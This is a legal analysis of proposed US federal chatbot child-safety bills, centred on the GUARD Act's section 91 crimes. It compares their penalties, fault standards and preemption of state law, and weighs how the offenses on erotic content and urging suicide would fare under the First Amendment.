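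The FTC would have to show that the company knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that objective circumstances fairly implied that it knew. The maximum penalty was set at $53,088 per violation in January 2025, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Five violations could therefore cost more than the $250,000 maximum for one offense under section 91, and a single violation that continued for 30 days could cost about $1.6 million.

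State attorneys general could also sue for damages on behalf of residents, whereas under the GUARD Act they could obtain only an injunction. The CHATBOT Act as filed would let them sue only over violations of its rules on family accounts and parental consent. Neither that bill nor the CHAT Act 2.0 gives families their own right to sue.

| Bill | Main duty | Mental state or standard of care | Furthest stage reached |
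|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act, chatbot part | Disclose that the chatbot is AI and advise breaks | Knew or should have known the user was a minor | Passed the House |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and controls; reasonable efforts against obscene content and help with suicide | Knowledge of age, actual or fairly implied | Approved by Senate Commerce |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limits on memory, advertising and habit-forming features | Knowledge of age, actual or fairly implied | Approved by Senate Commerce |
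| SAFE KIDS Act | Risk assessments and safeguards; no listed harmful content for children | Knowing or reckless for the content ban | Introduced in the Senate |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Reasonable measures against self-harm, sexual and romantic content | Lack of reasonable measures | Introduced in the Senate |
| GUARD Act, section 91 | No chatbot that does the listed sexual or self-harm acts with minors | Knowing or reckless | Approved by Senate Judiciary |

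### Would Congress override state chatbot laws?

Most of these bills would leave stricter state laws in place. The House package overrides a state law only if the two conflict, and it expressly preserves state laws that give minors greater protection, along with state contract, tort and product liability law. The Congressional Research Service calls this a federal floor. But 44 state attorneys general warned that the package could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Their concern makes more sense as a prediction about litigation than as a reading of the text, because companies could still argue in each case that a state rule conflicts with the federal one.

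The CHATBOT Act as filed also overrides only state laws that conflict with it. It has a clause preserving state laws that give stronger protection to "children", but the bill defines children as people under 13. If a state let 16-year-olds keep conversations about their health private, that law would conflict with a parent's right to read the full record in a family account, and the clause would not preserve it.

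The CHAT Act 2.0 preserves state privacy and data security laws unless they are inconsistent with it, but does not address other state laws. Courts would apply the ordinary presumption that Congress did not mean to displace those other laws.

A different bill may override state laws more broadly. Cruz previously sought an override of state AI laws in general, which the Senate overwhelmingly rejected in 2025. Zweifel-Keegan suggests in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that House negotiators may have expected White House support for their package in exchange for backing such an override later. Mitchell describes the GUARD Act as a critical part of Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AI Act, through which she intends to enact the president's national AI framework.

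If section 91 passed as part of a law that displaced state chatbot rules, families could have fewer remedies. A California teenager might lose the right to sue under SB 243, and only the Justice Department could enforce the new federal crime.

### The STOP CSAM Act and civil recklessness

Hawley and Durbin's STOP CSAM Act is about child sexual abuse material rather than chatbots. It would let more victims sue online platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated their abuse. Mollenkamp reported that it would also penalize certain platforms that fail to report child pornography on their sites.

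By 17 November the STOP CSAM Act was in a package of changes to the Senate's annual defense bill. In mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The act had apparently not become law by early December. To become law through the defense bill, it would have to survive negotiations between the two chambers, which often remove provisions unrelated to defense.

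Both Hawley bills use the word "recklessly", but it may mean different things in each. In *Farmer v. Brennan*, the Supreme Court observed that civil law generally treats people as reckless if they ignore a risk so obvious that they should have known of it, whereas criminal law generally requires that they actually knew. A victim suing under the STOP CSAM Act might therefore win without showing that anyone at the platform knew of the danger, and would have to meet only the civil standard of proof. But the victim would have to show that abuse took place and that the platform promoted or facilitated it, while Section 91 does not require any injury.

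The version of the STOP CSAM Act that the Judiciary Committee approved in 2025 would also make it a crime for providers to intentionally host child pornography or knowingly promote or facilitate certain abuse offenses. A provider could have to pay a victim for recklessness, but could not be convicted for it. Section 91, by contrast, allows a conviction for recklessness and gives victims no right to sue. Requiring more fault for a conviction than for damages is the more usual approach, because a conviction also condemns the defendant.

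The STOP CSAM Act would do little for most families suing chatbot companies, since suicide and ordinary erotic text are not child sexual abuse material. A bill Hawley and Durbin introduced on 16 November might help them more. It would stop companies from using arbitration agreements signed before a dispute to keep cases about minors harmed online out of court. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told senators the next day that letting victims sue achieves little if companies can move the cases into private arbitration, Mollenkamp reported.

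### Punishing companies or equipping parents

Supporters of the GUARD Act believe AI companions exploit children. The findings in the manager's amendment state that companions can manipulate emotions and influence behavior. If that is right, a parent's permission does not make a companion safe, and a company that knowingly exposes children to sexual content or self-harm deserves punishment. Before the markup, Hawley's spokesperson said, "These families deserve justice after their children lost their lives to AI chatbots."

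Cruz and Schatz think chatbots can help children if parents are in charge. Cruz said chatbots had "left many parents in the dark", according to the Office of Sen. Schatz's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*, and he argues that with guardrails AI can expand educational opportunities without compromising a child's safety. OpenAI called their bill a strong step toward a federal framework. Parental controls would cost the company less than losing teenage users would, though its support is not evidence that the bill is weak.

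The facts alleged in *Garcia* support both sides. Sewell's mother said she would have kept him off Character.AI if she had known its dangers, and the CHATBOT Act would have required a provider that knew he was 14 to notify a parent and get consent before he opened an account. But a parent who consents at sign-up cannot know what a chatbot will write six months later, and many parents will not read thousands of messages. Parental controls also do not punish managers who learn of a danger and leave the product unchanged.

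The bill from Senators Curtis, Schiff, Kim and Husted places more of the burden on companies, through safeguards that a regulator can check before a child is hurt. This approach depends on the FTC having the staff and the will to enforce it, but not on attentive parents or proof of what managers were thinking.

Many senators treat these approaches as compatible. Cruz and Schiff both voted for the GUARD Act, and Schiff called the CHATBOT Act "a first step", according to the Office of Sen. Curtis' *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids’ AI Chatbot Use*. The bills conflict most sharply over AI companions. The CHATBOT Act would let a 15-year-old use one with a parent's consent, whereas the GUARD Act would bar her even with that consent. Section 91 conflicts with none of the other bills, so Congress could add the crimes it creates to any of them, or drop the GUARD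 Act's companion ban and keep the crimes.

Civil liberties groups object to both approaches. Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, says the bill imposes a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers use AI. The Reason Foundation would prefer standards based on safety outcomes to a law that mandates one design of parental controls. Section 91 is closer to that preference than the CHATBOT Act because it lets providers choose their safeguards and penalizes them only for what the chatbot does. The foundation still opposed the GUARD Act as introduced, partly because companies could not tell in advance which outcomes would make them criminally liable.

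## Whether the offenses would survive the First Amendment

A provider charged under section 91 would almost certainly argue that the charge punishes speech. Both crimes depend on what a chatbot writes or shows to minors, so a court would have to decide whether the First Amendment protects that material. A few kinds of speech, such as obscenity, incitement and requests to commit a crime, have no protection, and Congress can generally ban them.

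Courts apply one of three levels of scrutiny to laws that restrict speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Most laws fail that test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review, the easiest test to pass, requires only a reasonable connection between the law and a legitimate purpose.

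### Sexual material that minors have no right to see

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who sold two magazines with pictures of nude women to a 16-year-old boy. Adults had a right to buy the magazines, but the Court held that New York could keep them from minors if legislators could rationally conclude that such material was harmful to minors. The law covered only material that appealed to minors' prurient interest in sex, was patently offensive by adult standards of what is suitable for minors, and had no redeeming social importance for them. Lawyers call such material "obscene for minors".

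The government relied on *Ginsberg* when it defended the Communications Decency Act's ban on sending minors indecent material online. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected the comparison because the New York law in *Ginsberg* was narrower in four ways. Section 91(b) resembles in all four ways the law the Court struck down.

| | New York law in *Ginsberg* | Federal law in *Reno* | Section 91(b) |
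|---|---|---|---|
| Can parents allow the material? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the law cover only commercial transactions? | Yes | No | No, though most providers are businesses |
| Does it exempt material with value for minors? | Yes | No | No |
| Who is a minor? | Anyone under 17 | Anyone under 18 | Anyone under 18 |

However, section 91(b) is more precise than the 1996 law. The Court worried that "indecent" might cover discussions of safe sex or prison rape, whereas section 91(b) applies mainly to erotic treatments of listed sexual acts. Age checks are also more practical now than in 1997, so a provider can more easily withhold erotica from children while still writing it for adults.

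*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) limits how far Congress can extend *Ginsberg*. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, using a definition modeled on obscenity law. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the ban down, 7–2. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that minors have significant First Amendment rights and that the special rule for obscenity covers only sexual material. The Court also required evidence that the games caused harm, and California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression.

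*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is the most helpful of these cases for the bill's supporters. Texas requires websites to check users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law, 6–3, applying only intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to such material and that the age check burdens adults only incidentally. The Texas law treats everyone under 18 as a minor, which makes the age limit in section 91(b) look less risky than it did after *Reno*. But the Texas law's definition of harmful material excludes material with serious value for minors.

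The two sides disagree about how far *Paxton* reaches. NetChoice's *Letter of Opposition to the GUARD Act* (2026) calls it a narrow ruling about pornography. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that the ruling applies much more broadly. NetChoice has the better reading, because Thomas's reasoning depends on minors having no right to see the material in question.

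### Fiction for a 17-year-old

The level of scrutiny for section 91(b) would therefore depend on what the chatbot produced. If it engages a 13-year-old user in degrading sexual role-play with no literary or educational value, the material is probably obscene for minors, and Congress can ban it under *Ginsberg*. If it helps a 17-year-old write an explicit love scene for a serious novel, the scene is probably not obscene for minors, and the ban would face strict scrutiny.

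In *Commonwealth v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), a case about displaying sexual books where minors could look through them, the Virginia Supreme Court held that a book is not harmful to minors if it has serious value for "a legitimate minority of normal, older adolescents". Under that approach, a book unsuitable for a 10-year-old can still be lawful to sell to teenagers. Section 91(b) has no similar rule, so it might apply even to a chatbot that shows a 16-year-old art student Correggio's *Leda and the Swan*, a Renaissance painting of a woman's sexual encounter with a swan.

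The government would struggle to defend those applications under strict scrutiny. Protecting children's well-being is a compelling interest, but *Brown* requires evidence that the particular speech harms them. There is little evidence that a well-written love scene harms a 17-year-old. Congress also had an obvious narrower option, which was to copy the Texas definition.

A court might not strike down the whole clause. To have a law struck down as overbroad, a challenger must show that it has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. Much of what section 91(b) covers is probably obscene for minors, since explicit sexual role-play with a young teenager rarely has serious value. A provider prosecuted over a teenager's novel would have a strong defense, but if the case involved role-play with a 13-year-old, the provider would have to persuade the court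 that the law is too broad to enforce against anyone.

A court could also try to save the clause by reading "erotically" to mean "in a way that is obscene for minors". Paragraph (A) makes that difficult because it lists "obscene material" separately. In *Reno* the Court refused to rewrite a law that was not readily open to a narrower reading.

### Whether "erotically" is too vague

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it lets the authorities enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this rule more strictly to laws that restrict speech, even when those laws aim to protect children. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, decided the same day as *Ginsberg*, the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a city board classify films as unsuitable for people under 16. The Court found that the ordinance's standards, which included an undefined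 reference to "sexual promiscuity", gave the board too little guidance.

Section 91(b) leaves less room for interpretation than the Dallas ordinance because the list of sexual acts limits most of what it covers. A provider can be fairly sure that describing a kiss is legal, but it cannot be sure when an explicit description stops being informative and becomes erotic. The government could answer that "lascivious" is no clearer, and the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to that word in *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994). But courts had already spent years interpreting it in pornography cases.

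The mental-state requirement only partly reduces the vagueness problem, because a provider can read every word of a story and still not know whether a jury would find it erotic. Vagueness is therefore a serious objection, but overbreadth is the stronger one because it would remain even if a court gave "erotically" a clear dictionary meaning.

### Why urging suicide fits no exception neatly

The exception for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge. The government can punish a call to break the law only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A chatbot that tells a teenager to kill herself tonight calls for imminent action, but suicide is legal in almost every state, so the action is not lawless there.

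Speech also loses protection when it is integral to a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court allowed Missouri to stop a union from picketing an ice company to force it into an illegal agreement. Prosecutors under section 91(c) would need to identify a crime, other than the speech itself, that the chatbot's words helped bring about. Where suicide is legal, there may be no such crime, which is why this argument failed in Minnesota's *Melchert-Dinkel* case.

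The government could argue that history supports a separate exception. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to let Congress create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing costs against benefits, but left room for categories that have historically been unprotected. In *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), the Court noted that Anglo-American law had punished or otherwise disapproved of suicide and assisted suicide for more than 700 years. A provider would reply that much of this tradition comes from a time when suicide was a crime, which made a person who urged it an accomplice.

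If no exception applies, the ban on urging suicide faces strict scrutiny, but it is much more likely to survive than the ban on erotic text. The interest in keeping children alive is as strong as any the government can claim. The words "solicits", "induces" and "coerces" exclude general discussion of suicide, so a chatbot could still explain the right-to-die debate or discuss *Romeo and Juliet*. Providers would point to crisis protocols and parental controls as less restrictive alternatives. But a message urging suicide is still dangerous if it ends with a crisis line, and a court could reasonably conclude that no alternative would work as well as a ban.

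Section 91(c) is narrower than Arkansas's Act 901, which a federal judge blocked while the case continued (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). Act 901 prohibited social media platforms from using features that they knew could harm users in certain ways, including by causing suicide. The judge found that it prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Section 91(c) applies only to minors and requires the chatbot to solicit, induce or coerce a particular act. If it had covered any chatbot that contributes to suicide, the Arkansas decision would be a much closer precedent.

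The clauses on violence and homicide fit the existing exceptions better. Homicide is a crime everywhere, and the First Amendment does not protect a request to commit one. The phrase "imminent unlawful physical or sexual violence" closely follows *Brandenburg*. However, the incitement exception also requires intent, which section 91 does not.

### Whether recklessness is enough

Strict liability would almost certainly be unconstitutional. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction under an ordinance that made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, even if the owner knew nothing of its contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only what they had read, so the public would lose access to lawful books. A chatbot company cannot read every reply in advance either, and would have an even stronger reason to block lawful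 ones.

*Smith* did not decide how much a bookseller must know. The New York law in *Ginsberg* required only that a seller have reason to suspect the material needed closer inspection, and it excused a seller who made an honest mistake about age after reasonably trying to check. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state for possessing child pornography. Those cases suggest that recklessness is enough for a provider that gives minors material obscene for them.

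*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) supports the same conclusion for another kind of unprotected speech. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and some of them frightened her. Colorado convicted him of stalking without proving he understood that the messages were threatening. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside, 7–2. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the state had to show he was at least reckless, meaning he was aware that others could regard his messages as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

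Supporters of the GUARD Act can cite *Counterman* to show that recklessness is sometimes enough to punish speech. But that case concerned true threats, which the First Amendment does not protect. A high level of fault cannot make protected speech punishable. If a 17-year-old has a right to receive an explicit love scene, the government cannot punish a company for providing it, even if the company does so deliberately.

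Kagan also explained that incitement requires intent because it is often close to political protest, so the law needs a wider margin of safety. This is a problem for the clause on imminent violence, because a provider could be guilty without intending violence, even though the content the clause covers fits an exception to the First Amendment. A court might read an intent requirement into the clause, as the Supreme Court did with another statute in *Hansen*, but few chatbot companies would then be guilty.

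Speech encouraging suicide falls somewhere between threats and incitement. Like a threat, a chatbot's instruction to kill oneself endangers the person who reads it, and telling a particular child to die is far from political debate. Those similarities favor a recklessness standard. A court is more likely to accept that standard if the verbs defining the offense stay narrow, because a broad ban on "encouraging" suicide could cover people arguing for assisted dying.

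### The critics' case after the amendment

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues that chatbot output is protected because developers make expressive choices when they design a system and users express themselves when they write prompts. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target*, which concerns state bills, compares a prompt to a search query or a social media post. FIRE lawyer John Coleman applied the argument to the GUARD Act in RealClearWire's *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026). He warned that developers will have to filter more speech than the bill targets because they cannot predict every output. The Supreme Court had a similar concern about booksellers in *Smith*.

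EFF predicted that the bill as introduced would lead companies to censor whole topics, block everyone under 18 or check every user's identity. It also objected that the bill treated a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. ITIF makes a similar point about the amended bill and adds that the bill is not content-neutral, so courts would normally apply strict scrutiny.

Age checks also burden adults. EFF notes that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank. Coleman asks whether a person in an abusive relationship would still seek a chatbot's advice after giving up their anonymity. That example may still apply now that only companion chatbots need age checks, because a chatbot that discusses a user's feelings might count as a companion.

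Many of these objections concern the companion ban or the age checks, which are separate from the crimes. Some also concern wording that is no longer in the bill. Coleman, for example, wrote eight days after the committee vote but criticized a ban on chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain content and a maximum penalty of $100,000.

| Criticism | Who makes it | Version criticized | After the amendment |
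|---|---|---|---|
| Every chatbot user must prove their age | EFF, NetChoice | Introduced text | Only companion users must do so |
| The crimes cover "encouraging" and "promoting" | FIRE's Coleman | Introduced text | No longer true |
| Criminal liability rests on a vague standard | Reason Foundation | Introduced text | "Poses a risk" is gone, but "erotically" is new |
| Companies will block teenagers from lawful chatbots | EFF, EFF | Both | Still a risk, since the crimes cover all chatbots |
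| Parents cannot consent for their children | ITIF, NetChoice | Both | Still true of companions |

The narrowing addresses the critics' objections better on self-harm than on sexual content. The self-harm offense no longer includes the verbs most likely to cover debate and fiction, but the sexual-content offense now also covers erotic descriptions that a teenager requests.

EFF recommends "targeted enforcement against bad actors" combined with privacy laws for everyone. Section 91 is closer to that idea than the rest of the bill. A company that knows its chatbot urges children to kill themselves is a plausible bad actor, and prosecuting it does not require anyone else to show identification. In her report for ITIF, Ambrose also recommends targeted safeguards for documented harms, though she does not propose new crimes.

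### Whether a chatbot's words are speech at all

Supporters reply more broadly that a chatbot's output is the behavior of a product, so regulating it is no different from regulating a faulty toy. In *Garcia*, the mother's lawyers argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a person's intent to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, they cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a 1983 case about a talking cat named Blackie. The cat's owners objected to paying for a business license, and the appeals court doubted that a cat had free-speech rights. Character Technologies called the precedent misplaced. The judge in *Garcia* declined to decide at that stage whether the output was speech.

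Supporters have better authority in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media sites select posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a company's choices might not be expressive if it leaves them to an AI system. A federal judge in California took a related view in August 2026 when he refused to block a state law on addictive feeds. He described personalized feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' own interests and held that they were not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

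Chatbot users have First Amendment rights even if chatbots do not. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mailing foreign communist propaganda because it violated the rights of the Americans who would receive it. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the digital rights group CDT argued that if chatbot output were unprotected, a government could forbid chatbots to recognize more than two genders.

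The product argument also fits section 91 poorly. A rule requiring an app to have a working age check regulates a feature, whatever the app writes, but section 91(b) applies because a passage is erotic, which a jury can decide only by reading it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny to a general ban on supporting terrorist groups where the support consisted of communicating a message. A court would probably treat section 91 the same way.

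The sponsors may have noticed the First Amendment problem. The introduced text defined a chatbot as software that produces "new expressive content or responses". Critiques including R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* quoted that phrase. The reported text of the U.S. Senate bill refers only to "responses", which removes the awkward admission that chatbot output is expressive but does not change what the software does.

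Congress has also declared in the bill's findings that protecting children from AI companions is a compelling interest. Courts decide for themselves whether an interest is compelling, although they give some weight to legislative findings. The committee changed "chatbots" to "companions" in this finding, so the finding now supports the companion ban more directly than the crimes, which cover every chatbot.

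### Age-verification and AI rulings in 2026

No court appears to have ruled on a chatbot-specific law by early December 2026. The nearest cases concern social media, and their results conflict. In February, a federal judge in Virginia blocked a law because its age checks burdened the rights of adults as well as minors, according to Law360's *Judge* (2026). In June, a judge in Nebraska blocked age verification and parental consent requirements but left in place a dashboard for parents, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

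In the most important decision, however, a divided Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law requiring parental consent before children under 16 can open social media accounts (*NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, 2026). NetChoice had cited its earlier victory over that law in its April letter on the GUARD Act, so the June ruling removed one of the letter's examples. *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) called the result an unusual setback for the group.

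Judge Eric Clay's lead opinion applied strict scrutiny and found the law narrowly tailored, even though he accepted that most of the evidence on social media showed only correlation. That makes the opinion more forgiving than *Brown*. He also doubted that NetChoice could assert children's rights, because its members profit from children's attention. A chatbot company that relied on teenagers' right to receive erotic stories could face the same objection, although a criminal defendant can also assert its own rights.

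*Yost* would give the government only limited help in defending the offenses in court. JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors* quotes Clay as writing that his reasoning did not cover parental consent as "a tool to impose a value judgment about subject matter", and Section 91(b) singles out a subject. The companion ban is less tied to one subject, but unlike the Ohio law, it does not let parents consent.

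The ruling closest to generative AI concerned Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. In September a federal judge denied xAI's request to block the ban. He found that the balance of interests strongly favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He also based the decision partly on xAI's waiting almost three months to sue, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized as a poor reason to discount a loss of speech rights. The ruling suggests that judges take sexual harm from AI seriously, but it does not establish that AI output is unprotected.

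### The safest and most exposed clauses

The parts of section 91 most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge cover speech the government can already ban. They include the clauses on obscene material and obscene images of child sexual abuse, and the phrase "engages minors in" when applied to a chatbot that gets a child to perform a real sexual act. The ban on soliciting a minor to commit homicide is nearly as likely to survive because the First Amendment doesn't protect requests for a killing, though a defendant would argue that the Constitution requires intent. That argument is stronger against the clause on imminent violence because *Brandenburg*'s test for incitement requires intent.

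The ban on soliciting or coercing suicide and self-injury would probably survive too, most likely under strict scrutiny. The word "induces" is somewhat riskier, because a court could read it to cover months of gloomy but sincere conversation that influenced a teenager. The ban would then punish much more than direct requests. Requiring proof that the chatbot urged a specific act would reduce that risk.

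The words most open to a First Amendment challenge are "erotically describes" and "erotically simulates" when they apply to text for older teenagers. They go beyond what *Ginsberg* allowed because they have no exception for work of serious value, and the bill does not define them. A court would probably protect a provider charged over a 17-year-old's novel. The odds that it would strike the words down in all cases are close to even, because so much of what they cover has no value for minors.

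Striking those words would not invalidate the rest of the law. The reported text added a severability clause, which tells courts to keep whatever is valid if they strike down one provision or application. In *Reno*, the Supreme Court deleted "or indecent" from one part of the Communications Decency Act and left the ban on obscenity in force. A court could treat section 91(b) similarly, but that would remove most of what makes it broader than existing obscenity law. Congress could avoid that result by replacing "erotically" with the definition of material harmful to minors that the Supreme Court accepted in *Paxton*.
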